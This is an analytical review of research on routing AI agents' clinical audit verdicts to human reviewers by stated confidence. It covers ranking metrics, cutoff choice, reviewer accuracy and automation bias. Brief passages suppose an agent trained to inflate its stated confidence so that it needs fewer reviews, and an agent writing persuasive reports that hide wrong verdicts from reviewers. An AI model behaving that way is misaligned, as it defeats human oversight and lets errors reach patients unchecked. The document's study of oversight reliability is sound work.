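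Stated confidence did not reveal the mistakes in the cirrhosis case described earlier, in which 13 of the 16 systems wrongly gave a definite answer. Chatrath and colleagues report that those 13 systems stated confidence of 78% to 100%. Of the three systems that correctly answered Lack of Data, GLM-5.2 stated 95%, Qwen 3.7 Plus 50% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0%. If answers below 75% confidence had been sent to a clinician, the clinician would have seen two of the three correct answers and none of the wrong ones. (DeepSeek's 0% may have meant that the record didn't settle the question, not that the model doubted its verdict.) This is a single case chosen to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often confidence is a better guide.

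### Ranking and calibration

An agent is well calibrated if it is right about nine times in ten when it says it is 90% confident. It ranks its cases well if it tends to give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. An agent can be well calibrated without ranking well, or rank well without being well calibrated, as shown by two invented agents that give the same verdicts on the same five cases.

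| Case | Verdict | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | Right | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | Wrong | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | Wrong | 70% | 60% |

Agent B gives 60% confidence on all five cases and gets three right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding what to review, because any cutoff accepts all five cases or none. Agent A's confidence is far too high, averaging 87% when it is right 60% of the time. Yet a cutoff of 93% accepts two cases, both right, and leaves three for the reviewer, including both mistakes.

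Taking 40 points off each of A's percentages would make it underconfident instead, but a cutoff of 53% would then accept the same two cases. READY finds its cutoff by checking which answers were right on the development cases, so only the order of the percentages matters. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes the same point about confidence scores in general. Calibration matters when the number is taken at face value, for example by a clinician reading "90%" in a report or by a cost-based rule such as Chow's.

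### AUROC and AURC

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) writes it as a count over pairs. With $n_R$ right answers, $n_W$ wrong ones and $s$ for stated confidence, that is

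$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(s_i=s_j)\right]$$

Agent A has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except case 4 against case 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For agent B, all six pairs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that rescaling the percentages while keeping their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so recalibrating an agent does not fix a poor ranking.

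The risk-coverage curve is closer to what an organisation experiences. It shows the error rate among accepted cases (the risk) for each share of cases accepted (the coverage), starting with the most confident. AURC is the area under that curve, and lower is better. For agent A, accepting one case gives an error rate of 0, and so does accepting two. Accepting three gives 1/3, four gives 1/4 and all five 2/5:

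$$\text{AURC} = \tfrac15\left(0+0+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac25\right)\approx 0.197$$

If Agent A's confidence carried no information, its expected error rate would be 0.4 at every coverage, so its expected AURC would also be 0.4. A perfect ranking of the same five verdicts would give an AURC of 0.13. Agent A's AURC is about 75% of the way from 0.4 to 0.13. *PropUQ-MAS* uses this fraction under the name "prediction rejection ratio".

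An accurate agent has a low AURC almost regardless of how it ranks its cases, because it has few errors to rank. Across the 16 systems in the study, AURC correlates with accuracy at −0.80. AUROC is therefore better for comparing the signals themselves.

### How well the 16 systems rank their own answers

The table combines results from both papers. Accuracy, AUROC, AURC and the accuracy on each system's more confident half come from the 375 development cases. Calibration error, which covers all 750 cases, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten bands of confidence, so 0.05 means an average gap of 5 percentage points. The last column shows how many different confidence percentages each system used on the 375 held-out cases.

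| System | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | AURC | Accuracy, more confident half (%) | Calibration error | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4 | 0.711 | 0.219 | 79.8 | 0.187 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 0.681 | 0.203 | 83.7 | 0.046 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 0.680 | 0.169 | 83.1 | 0.064 | 25 |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4 | 0.676 | 0.255 | 79.8 | 0.191 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.5 | 0.664 | 0.229 | 79.2 | 0.192 | 15 |
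| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9 | 0.661 | 0.261 | 76.1 | 0.156 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 | 0.652 | 0.172 | 83.7 | 0.090 | 25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7 | 0.652 | 0.168 | 82.8 | 0.130 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9 | 0.645 | 0.195 | 79.9 | 0.229 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | 0.640 | 0.189 | 81.8 | 0.194 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5 | 0.628 | 0.248 | 75.9 | 0.215 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.7 | 0.619 | 0.223 | 79.3 | 0.251 | 5 |
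| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.4 | 0.618 | 0.235 | 78.0 | 0.262 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.8 | 0.602 | 0.263 | 75.4 | 0.219 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 0.601 | 0.222 | 79.2 | 0.153 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 0.563 | 0.261 | 74.5 | 0.256 | 4 |

These are weak signals. The average AUROC is 0.64, which means that when a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the agent is more confident in the wrong one over a third of the time, counting ties as half. Sonnet 5 has one of the better signals, but about 30% of its mistakes are still in the more confident half of its cases, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for a useless signal. On a scale where 0% is useless and 100% is perfect, the AURC figures put Gemini 3.1 Pro at roughly 12%, GPT-5.4 at 22%, Sonnet 5 at 31% and Qwen 3.7 Plus at 43%.

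Mistakes in the reference verdicts may explain part of this. If about 6% of the verdicts are wrong, as the clinicians' check suggested, up to 23 of Sonnet 5's 103 apparent mistakes on the development half could be correct answers. If Sonnet 5 was as confident in those as in its other correct answers, its true AUROC would be about 0.73 instead of 0.68. The real effect is probably smaller, since disputed cases tend to be hard. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents on two benchmarks, also found that agents' failures became easier to predict after its team removed grading errors.

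The differences between systems are uncertain too. With about 100 mistakes in 375 cases, each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.03, and the standard deviation across the 16 systems is only 0.037. Qwen 3.7 Plus almost certainly ranks its answers better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap of 0.08 between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is less certain, because it is only about two standard errors of the difference. Chatrath and colleagues also used these same cases to pick that pair for its similar accuracy and different confidence signals, which tends to exaggerate the gap. The pair's review shares on the held-out cases are better evidence, because the team looked at those cases only after picking the pair.

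### Does a more accurate agent know its mistakes better?

Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of −0.12, which the READY paper describes as "essentially uncorrelated." Sixteen systems are too few to establish that, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to +0.40 and dropping Qwen 3.7 Plus alone changes the correlation to +0.06. The systems are also not independent, since five come from OpenAI and three from Google.

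The 16 systems also cover a narrow range of accuracy, from 66% to 76%, which makes any relationship between accuracy and AUROC hard to see. Agents in the Princeton tracker range from 17% to 80% in accuracy, and its figures give a correlation of about +0.53 between the two measures. The tracker uses different tasks, and its 15 agents are also too few to be conclusive, but its figures are a reason not to assume that accuracy and AUROC are unrelated in general.

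Accuracy is still a poor guide to how well any particular agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of 0.54, tied for the lowest. The highest AUROC, 0.75, belongs to an agent with 74.6% accuracy. Princeton University's team reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while the ability to tell successes from failures has stagnated and in some cases got worse. Buyers therefore should not expect a "better calibrated" new model to need less review.

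### Too few percentages to choose from

A cutoff can only separate cases for which the agent stated different percentages. Over all 750 cases, GPT-5.4-mini used 36 different values and Gemini 3.1 Pro used five. The Gemini models stated 100% on up to 73% of cases, and no cutoff can divide those. However, more values do not guarantee more information, since GPT-5.4 used 32 on the held-out half and has the second-worst AUROC.

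At the 76% target, Gemini 3.1 Pro sends every case to a person in the study, because the strictest cutoff short of reviewing everything still accepts about two thirds of the cases. The resulting reliability is the 90% that the study assumes for the reviewer, and the agent contributes nothing.

The finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro can meet the target only with full review is due as much to the study's five-point safety margin as to the five values. On the development half, the model's strictest cutoff reached between 76% and 81%, probably about 79%, so it met the target but not the margin. On the held-out half, the same cutoff reached 83.8% with 33.6% review, and its lower confidence bound was 80.8%. The finding is therefore correct under the study's rule, but the held-out results show that this cutoff would have passed without full review.

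An organisation could also avoid the problem by reviewing a random share of the tied cases. By the reliability formula, reviewing everything below 100% confidence plus about a fifth of the cases at 100% would have reached 81% on the development half, with roughly 42% of cases reviewed in total. The study considers only fixed cutoffs, so it does not test this.

### An indeterminate verdict is an answer

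READY applies the same confidence cutoff whatever the verdict, because an indeterminate verdict can be the right answer. The alternative policy mentioned earlier, which sends every indeterminate verdict to a person, nevertheless needed slightly less review on average. The results for all 16 systems on the held-out cases show why:

| Verdict the agent gave | Average stated confidence | Share right | AUROC among these verdicts |
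|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89.4% | 85.6% | 0.639 |
| No | 89.1% | 65.7% | 0.611 |
| Lack of Data | 83.9% | 54.4% | 0.614 |
| Medically Ambiguous | 79.7% | 33.6% | 0.668 |

Accuracy is 52 points lower for Medically Ambiguous than for Yes, but stated confidence is only 10 points lower, so stated confidence does not reflect most of the difference in risk.

Coarse cutoffs could have caused some of the difference in review, so Chatrath and colleagues also compared the least review each policy needed to reach a given reliability on the held-out cases. At 80% reliability, the alternative policy needed more review for 10 of the 16 systems, but 2.2 points less on average. At 85%, it needed more for 6 of 15 systems, but 5.2 points less on average.

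READY objects that the alternative sends every indeterminate verdict to review whatever the cutoff, so it requires a minimum amount of review even when the reliability target is low. This is a real drawback, since Opus 5 needs 19.2% review to reach 80% reliability under the alternative, but only 10.4% using confidence alone. READY adds that the alternative works only because indeterminate verdicts happen to be unreliable on this benchmark, and that nothing in the policy would detect a change. That is true, but a confidence cutoff also depends on a pattern found in the development cases, and a new test on held-out cases would expose a change in either.

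READY also wrongly concludes that a single cutoff discards no information that a rule using the verdict could recover. Its reason is that confidence still ranks cases within each type of verdict. The AUROCs in the last column do show that confidence adds information to the verdict. But the verdict would add nothing to confidence only if a No at 89% were right about as often as a Yes at 89%, and the averages suggest that it is not. The obvious next policy is a separate cutoff for each verdict, though most systems answer Medically Ambiguous too rarely for 375 development cases to set the cutoff for that verdict well.

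### Confidence in other kinds of agent work

Stated confidence can reveal mistakes much better than it does in clinical audit. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models do web research and answer exam questions, stating their confidence at every step. Their last-step confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. It was about 0.89 on BrowseComp, which has questions whose answers are hard to find online, and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions.

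A likely reason is that an agent looking for a hidden fact can usually tell whether it has found it, by checking that the page matches all the clues. In an audit, an agent can find all the evidence and still misapply the rule without any sign of the mistake. Clinicians checked the AI reports behind the reference verdicts in CliniCARE-Bench, and 38% of the errors they flagged were misapplied criteria, while 24% were missed evidence. These figures are only suggestive, because those reports came from a different set-up in which the systems had the full decision rules.

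Li and colleagues also found that confidence reveals little about mistakes until a run is nearly over. Halfway through, none of their signals had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Agents dropped one line of search and started another at least once in 87% of BrowseComp runs, so an early confidence score may refer to an approach that the agent later abandons. This is a problem for policies in which an agent hands over partway through because it is unsure. Collecting confidence only at the end, as READY does, looks sensible in comparison.

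### Other signals and what they cost

Instead of asking a language model for a percentage, researchers can measure its confidence using the probability it assigns to each token, or piece of text, it produces. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated token probabilities and 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence. But when Li and colleagues tested agents, the last percentage the agent stated beat every measure based on token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

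Scoring an agent's run means combining the probabilities from its many steps into one number, and the method of combining them can matter more than the signal itself. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), one such score had an AUROC of 0.725 on a set of telecom support tasks, but combining the same probabilities differently lowered it to 0.228, far worse than guessing. Providers of closed models generally don't release the full probabilities, so this signal is unavailable for many commercial agents.

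One check that needs no access to the model's internals is to run the agent several times and see whether its answers agree. With eight runs per task, Li and colleagues found that most agreement measures were worse at revealing mistakes than a single stated confidence percentage on web research, though some were better on the exam questions. Agreement also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time. CliniCARE-Bench ran five systems three times each on a subset of 148 cases, and each system gave the same wrong verdict in all three runs on 13.5% to 20.9% of cases.

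Those runs allow a rough estimate of how much accepting only unanimous verdicts would improve accuracy in READY. Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict three times on 79.7% of the cases and was right on 80.5% of those, compared with an average accuracy of 72.7%. This rule would therefore raise accuracy on accepted cases by about 8 points and send 20% of cases to review. Using Opus 5's stated confidence instead does about as well, raising accuracy by nearly 7 points with 22% of cases sent to review, although the model and the mix of cases are different.

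Stated confidence is available from the first run, whereas repetition adds the cost of more runs. Chatrath and colleagues report a cost of $2.05 per run for Opus 5, so two more runs cost $4.10 per case. If a review takes ten minutes at a hypothetical $100 an hour, the same money would pay for reviewing about a quarter of all cases, which is more than Opus 5 needs at the 76% target. Repetition makes more sense for GPT-5.4-mini, where two extra runs cost 40 cents and would break even if they cut the review share by about 2.4 points.

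A separately trained model can also judge the answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one that works on models whose internals are hidden. In a test on 1,953 examples, it beat the other signals, but reaching 95% accuracy for the whole system required a person to check 79% of the responses. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a predictor on how an agent's confidence develops over its whole run, including how uncertain the early steps are and how stable the confidence remains. Both approaches need past cases with known outcomes, which an organisation using READY would already have from its development half.

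### When confidence decides what gets checked

Training can make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small, 7-billion-parameter model according to how well its stated confidence matched the outcome. In two text-based game environments, this made its confidence a usable early warning of failure without lowering the success rate. A test on online shopping tasks was inconclusive. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. The first skill is more useful for READY, because the cutoff has to separate one case from another.

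The same flexibility creates a risk, because a developer who rewarded an agent for needing fewer reviews, rather than for stating its confidence accurately, would probably raise its stated confidence without reducing its mistakes. No published study seems to have tested this directly for agents under a review policy, so it is unclear how much less useful stated confidence would become for finding mistakes.

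Adding five points to every confidence percentage before the READY evaluation has no effect, because the cutoff also moves up by five points. The exception is when many percentages reach 100%, which leaves fewer possible cutoffs and may mean the agent needs more review. A shift after the cutoff is fixed can let mistakes through. If an organisation reviews everything below 90% and a model update then adds five points to every percentage, cases that used to get between 85% and 89% are no longer checked. The AUROC doesn't reveal this change, because the ranking stays the same. An organisation can therefore choose a cutoff using only the order of the percentages, but it can't safely keep that cutoff unless the percentages keep their meaning over time.

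The organisation might not notice a fall in accuracy on accepted cases, because its reviewers never see them. READY requires a new evaluation when the model changes, but vendors sometimes update a model without much notice, and the cases can change too. Chatrath and colleagues say monitoring after deployment is important, but their paper does not cover how to design it. The simplest method is to check a random sample of accepted cases. If accuracy on those cases fell from 85% to 75%, a sample of about 90 would reveal the drop four times out of five, assuming the checkers are always right. For an organisation with 1,000 audits a month, doing this monthly would add nine percentage points to the review share, and READY's formula does not include this extra review.

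## How accurate the human reviewer is

In the clinical study, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a human reviewer gets 90% of the cases that READY's policies send to review right, whichever agent wrote the report and wherever the cutoff is. No person reviewed any of these cases, and each one counted as 0.9 of a success. The paper does not explain why they chose 90%.

At the 76% target, Claude Sonnet 5's policy accepted 264 of the 375 held-out cases, and the paper's figures imply that the agent was right on 221 of them. The other 111 cases went to the hypothetical reviewer, who is credited with 99.9 successes. That brings the total to about 321 correct cases, which gives the reported reliability of 85.6%. The agent's own verdict was right on about 61 of those 111 cases, so the assumption about the reviewer adds about 39 correct cases that nobody observed.

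For an average audit, 90% accuracy is plausible, since clinicians agreed with 91% of the reference verdicts they checked. But they agreed much less often when the three AI systems behind those verdicts had disagreed with each other, and the cases an agent is unsure of are probably more like these.

### If the reviewer does worse on hard cases

READY's general formula lets the reviewer's accuracy change with the cutoff, and Chatrath and colleagues warn that the cases sent to the reviewer may be systematically harder. However, the clinical study uses a single accuracy figure for the reviewer at every cutoff.

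If reviewers are right on only 80% of the cases they receive, Sonnet 5's reliability falls from 85.6% to 82.6%, because it sends 29.6% of its cases to review and reviewers are 10 points less accurate on them. GPT-5.4 sends 39.2% of its cases to review, and its reliability falls from 82.8% to 78.9%. Both remain above the 76% target, but a policy qualifies only if its lower confidence bound (a deliberately cautious estimate of its reliability) also reaches the target. Sonnet 5 still qualifies because its bound falls only to 79.6%, while GPT-5.4 fails because its bound falls from 79.7% to 75.8%.

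A hospital could easily miss this problem. A clinician who is right on 94% of the cases Sonnet 5 accepts and 80% of the cases it sends for review has an overall accuracy of 90%. Testing that clinician on a random sample of audits would appear to confirm the study's assumption, but the policy uses the clinician only on the cases sent for review, where their accuracy is 80%.

The study also applies this single number to all 16 agents. An agent that writes persuasive reports for its wrong verdicts would make its reviewer less accurate than an agent whose mistakes are obvious, but the study has no way to detect the difference.

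### The lowest reviewer accuracy that still qualifies

Chatrath and colleagues report a break-even figure for each policy, which is the lowest reviewer accuracy at which it would still qualify. If $L$ is the lower confidence bound calculated with a 90% reviewer, $Y$ the target and $1-c$ the review share, their definition works out as

$$a_h^{\min} = 0.90 - \frac{L - Y}{1-c}$$

The numerator is how far the policy clears the target. Dividing by the review share converts that into the number of points the reviewer can lose. For GPT-5.4, it is $0.90 - 0.037/0.392$, or about 0.805. These are some of the results at the 76% target:

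| System | Review share (%) | Lower bound with a 90% reviewer (%) | Break-even reviewer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3 | 81.1 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6 | 82.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.9 | 77.7 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9 | 72.5 | None |

GLM-5.2 fails even with a perfect reviewer. It sends so few cases to review that raising the reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 100% adds only 1.1 of the 3.5 points it needs.

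The break-even figure is probably the most useful number in the profile because it turns the assumption about reviewer accuracy into a requirement that a hospital can check. GPT-5.6 Luna no longer qualifies if reviewers are right 88% of the time, while GPT-5.5 still qualifies if they are right only two-thirds of the time. The relevant figure is the reviewers' accuracy on the cases the policy sends them, with that agent's report in front of them.

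### Choosing a new cutoff for a different reviewer

A break-even figure applies to a policy that is already fixed, but an organisation that knows its reviewers are right 80% of the time could choose a different cutoff from the start. Chatrath and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole procedure for five assumed accuracies. For each accuracy, they used 31 reliability targets for each of 16 systems, which gave 496 policies. The last two columns of the table are for the 76% target.

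| Assumed reviewer accuracy (%) | Mean review share (%) | Policies that qualify | Highest target met with some cases left to the agent (%) | GPT-5.4 review share (%) | Sonnet 5 review share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76.3 | 318 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 41.6 |
| 85 | 65.1 | 472 | 80.5 | 49.9 | 29.6 |
| 90 | 53.0 | 469 | 85 or more | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| 95 | 44.6 | 467 | 85 or more | 29.3 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 38.9 | 463 | 85 or more | 27.2 | 25.6 |

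The mean review share nearly halves from the top row to the bottom, although the agents' behavior is the same throughout. When the reviewer is 80% accurate, 311 of the 496 policies send every case to a person. The other 185 review about 36% of cases on average, so the high mean comes mostly from the 311. Chatrath and colleagues describe those 311 as qualifying only by not deploying, but they cannot all qualify, because full review by an 80% accurate reviewer gives exactly 80% reliability, which misses every higher target.

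The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, the paper's main example, depends heavily on how accurate the reviewer is assumed to be. The gap in review share is 27 points if the reviewer is 80% accurate, 10 if 90% accurate and under 2 if perfect. Part of the reason is that when the reviewer is only slightly better than the agent, each review gains little, and sending the wrong cases wastes much of that gain. An organisation with mediocre reviewers therefore has more reason to care how well an agent's confidence identifies its mistakes. Opus 5, by contrast, needs 22.4% review at every assumed accuracy from 80% to 95%.

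More policies qualify with an 85% accurate reviewer than with a 100% accurate one. A better reviewer lets the procedure reach its target on the development cases with fewer reviews, so it accepts more of the agent's work unreviewed and is more likely to miss the target if that work is worse on the held-out cases. GPT-5.6 Luna is an example at the 76% target. With an 80% reviewer, its review rate is 56.0% and it qualifies. With an 85% reviewer, the review rate falls to 41.6% and the lower bound drops to about 74%, so it fails. With a 90% reviewer, the review rate is still 41.6%, and it narrowly qualifies.

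### The limit at 85%

In their announcement, Xue and colleagues present it as a research finding that "reliability tops out at the human reviewer's own accuracy". They add that when the reviewer is 90% accurate, every system is "driven to full human review by a target of about 85%". This limit comes largely from two numbers the team chose.

Chatrath and colleagues report that no agent reached 90% on its accepted cases at any cutoff, so with a 90% reviewer, reliability can equal 90% only if the reviewer takes everything. Because of the study's five-point safety margin, a target of 85% requires a reliability of 90% on the development half:

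$$0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 = a_h$$

and only full review gets there. With a 95% reviewer, the same reasoning puts the limit at 90%. With a 90% reviewer and a margin of 2 points, it would be 88%. What the agents contribute to the result is that none of them was right 90% of the time even on its most confident cases, which is a real finding but a different one.

The held-out results also suggest that agents can handle more cases without review at an 85% target than the announcement implies. The cutoff chosen for Sonnet 5 at the 80% target sent 41.6% of held-out cases to review and had a lower bound of 85.6%, so it would also have passed at 85%. GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen 3.7 Plus and both DeepSeek models also had lower bounds above 85%, with review shares between 62% and 85%. An organisation can't adopt a cutoff for a stricter target because it passed on the held-out cases, since that defeats the purpose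 of holding them back. But the need for full review at 85% comes from the selection rule and the assumed reviewer, not from the results on new cases.

The paper's wording is also weaker than the announcement's. The caption to its main graph says that every system's review share at the 85% target "exceeds 90%", which does not necessarily mean full review. The sensitivity analysis records at least one policy that met the 85% target while leaving some cases to the agent. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no agent reached 90% at any cutoff. The most likely explanation is that a very strict cutoff accepted only a handful of cases, and the agent happened to get nearly all of them right on the development half. For a buyer, that policy would be almost the same as full review.

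An agent and a reviewer together can be more accurate than the reviewer alone. When the reviewer was assumed to be 80% accurate, one policy qualified at a target of 77.5%, so it must have reached at least 82.5% on the development half. This is possible because some agents are right more than 80% of the time on the cases where they are confident. The combined accuracy cannot exceed that of the reviewer or of the agent's accepted work, whichever is higher.

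### How often people correct an AI's mistakes

A reviewer has to confirm the agent's right answers and correct its wrong ones, and people are not equally good at the two. Let $b$ be the agent's accuracy on the cases sent for review, as before, $k$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer keeps, and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Then

$$a_h = b\,k + (1-b)\,f$$

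For Sonnet 5, $b$ is about 0.55. If reviewers keep 98% of its right answers, they would have to correct 80% of its wrong ones to reach 90% accuracy, but only 31% to reach the break-even accuracy of 67.7%. For GPT-5.4, they would have to correct 58% to break even.

Studies of professionals have found correction rates well below 80%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

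If clinicians corrected Sonnet 5's mistakes as often as the very experienced radiologists corrected the AI's, and kept 98% of its right answers, they would be about 74% accurate on the reviewed cases. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, they would be 63% accurate. Sonnet 5 would qualify at the first rate but not the second, and GPT-5.4 would fail at both. This calculation is rough because reading a mammogram differs from auditing a chart. READY's reviewers would also know that the agent was unsure, whereas the experiment was designed to make the AI look trustworthy.

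Doctors have done no better when checking written AI output. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* outlines a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Three quarters of the physicians had rated the drafts as safe.

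Training does not seem to solve the problem. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions to one group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and that those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

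Checking an agent's work is also difficult because there is a long record to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed small but important errors when working from a detailed list of the agent's steps. A redesigned display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. They often missed the defects yet felt highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

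Some of this inaccuracy comes from how people check work in general. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two trials of peer review that used scientific papers no AI had written. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine.

Some evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether an algorithm could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The algorithm did hardly better than chance, so the doctors who had help were apparently not copying the chatbot's conclusions. The comparison did not test whether they would have caught its mistakes, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that the experimental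 research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Clinicians auditing charts as part of their job, and applying their own hospital's standards, may well do better than people in an experiment.

### When a person improves on the AI

Even an inattentive reviewer catches some errors, so review can help even when correction rates are poor. Whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone depends a lot on how good the person is to begin with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

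The average combines two opposite results, and the difference matters for READY. When the AI was better at the task, adding a person made performance worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. At classifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

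READY assumes that the human reviewer is 90% accurate, while the agents score between 66% and 76% on the clinical audit, which puts the audit firmly in the second group. If clinicians are that much better than the agents, the meta-analysis supports the study's optimism about review. But the READY paper gives no score for clinicians doing these audits alone. If they are no better than the agents on the difficult cases, review could lower reliability.

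In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern. They used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allow the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is mildly encouraging for READY's policy, which also divides work by giving the agent the cases it is confident in. However, the finding is an exploratory correlation and concerns dividing tasks more than sorting cases. The agents may also have made mistakes in coding the papers, since the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

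### Seeing the agent's answer first, and fatigue

READY does not specify whether the reviewer sees the agent's verdict before forming a view. The order probably affects both accuracy and cost. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists became less accurate when they saw wrong suggestions while making up their minds. A clinician who audits the chart before opening the agent's report is less likely to be misled in this way, but saves little time.

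Hiding the verdict also deprives reviewers of useful advice, since more than half of the verdicts that Sonnet 5 sends for review are right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, which is a problem for a policy designed to send people the hard cases.

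The effect of fatigue on reviewer accuracy is less certain. Veeva's registration of the trial with AI-trained physicians, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists tiredness during long shifts and reduced vigilance among the likely causes of over-reliance, but six cases per physician are too few to test either well. A hospital with 1,000 audits a month would need 392 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5, or about 65 and 49 hours of work at a hypothetical ten minutes per review. If accuracy declines with workload, GPT-5.4's cases would also be reviewed less accurately, which is missed by assuming a constant 90% reviewer accuracy. However, reviewers of uncertain cases see mistakes often, which may keep them more alert than checking work that is nearly always right.

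### Measuring the reviewer

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that most evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in the United States often override risk scores, but typically make worse decisions when they do. People rely too much on algorithms even after being trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Green worries more that requiring human review makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame for its errors onto the reviewer. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

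Chatrath and colleagues cite both Green and the 2024 meta-analysis, and reply that READY does not assume that review helps. It uses the reviewer's measured accuracy or, if there is no measurement, a declared assumption that anyone can change. They also say that future evaluations should measure reviewers' accuracy directly. This is a good defence of the method, but it is less convincing for the clinical study, which assumes that review helps a great deal by giving reviewers 90% accuracy on cases where Sonnet 5 managed 55%. The break-even figures are the study's best answer to Green, because they show what evidence an agency would need.

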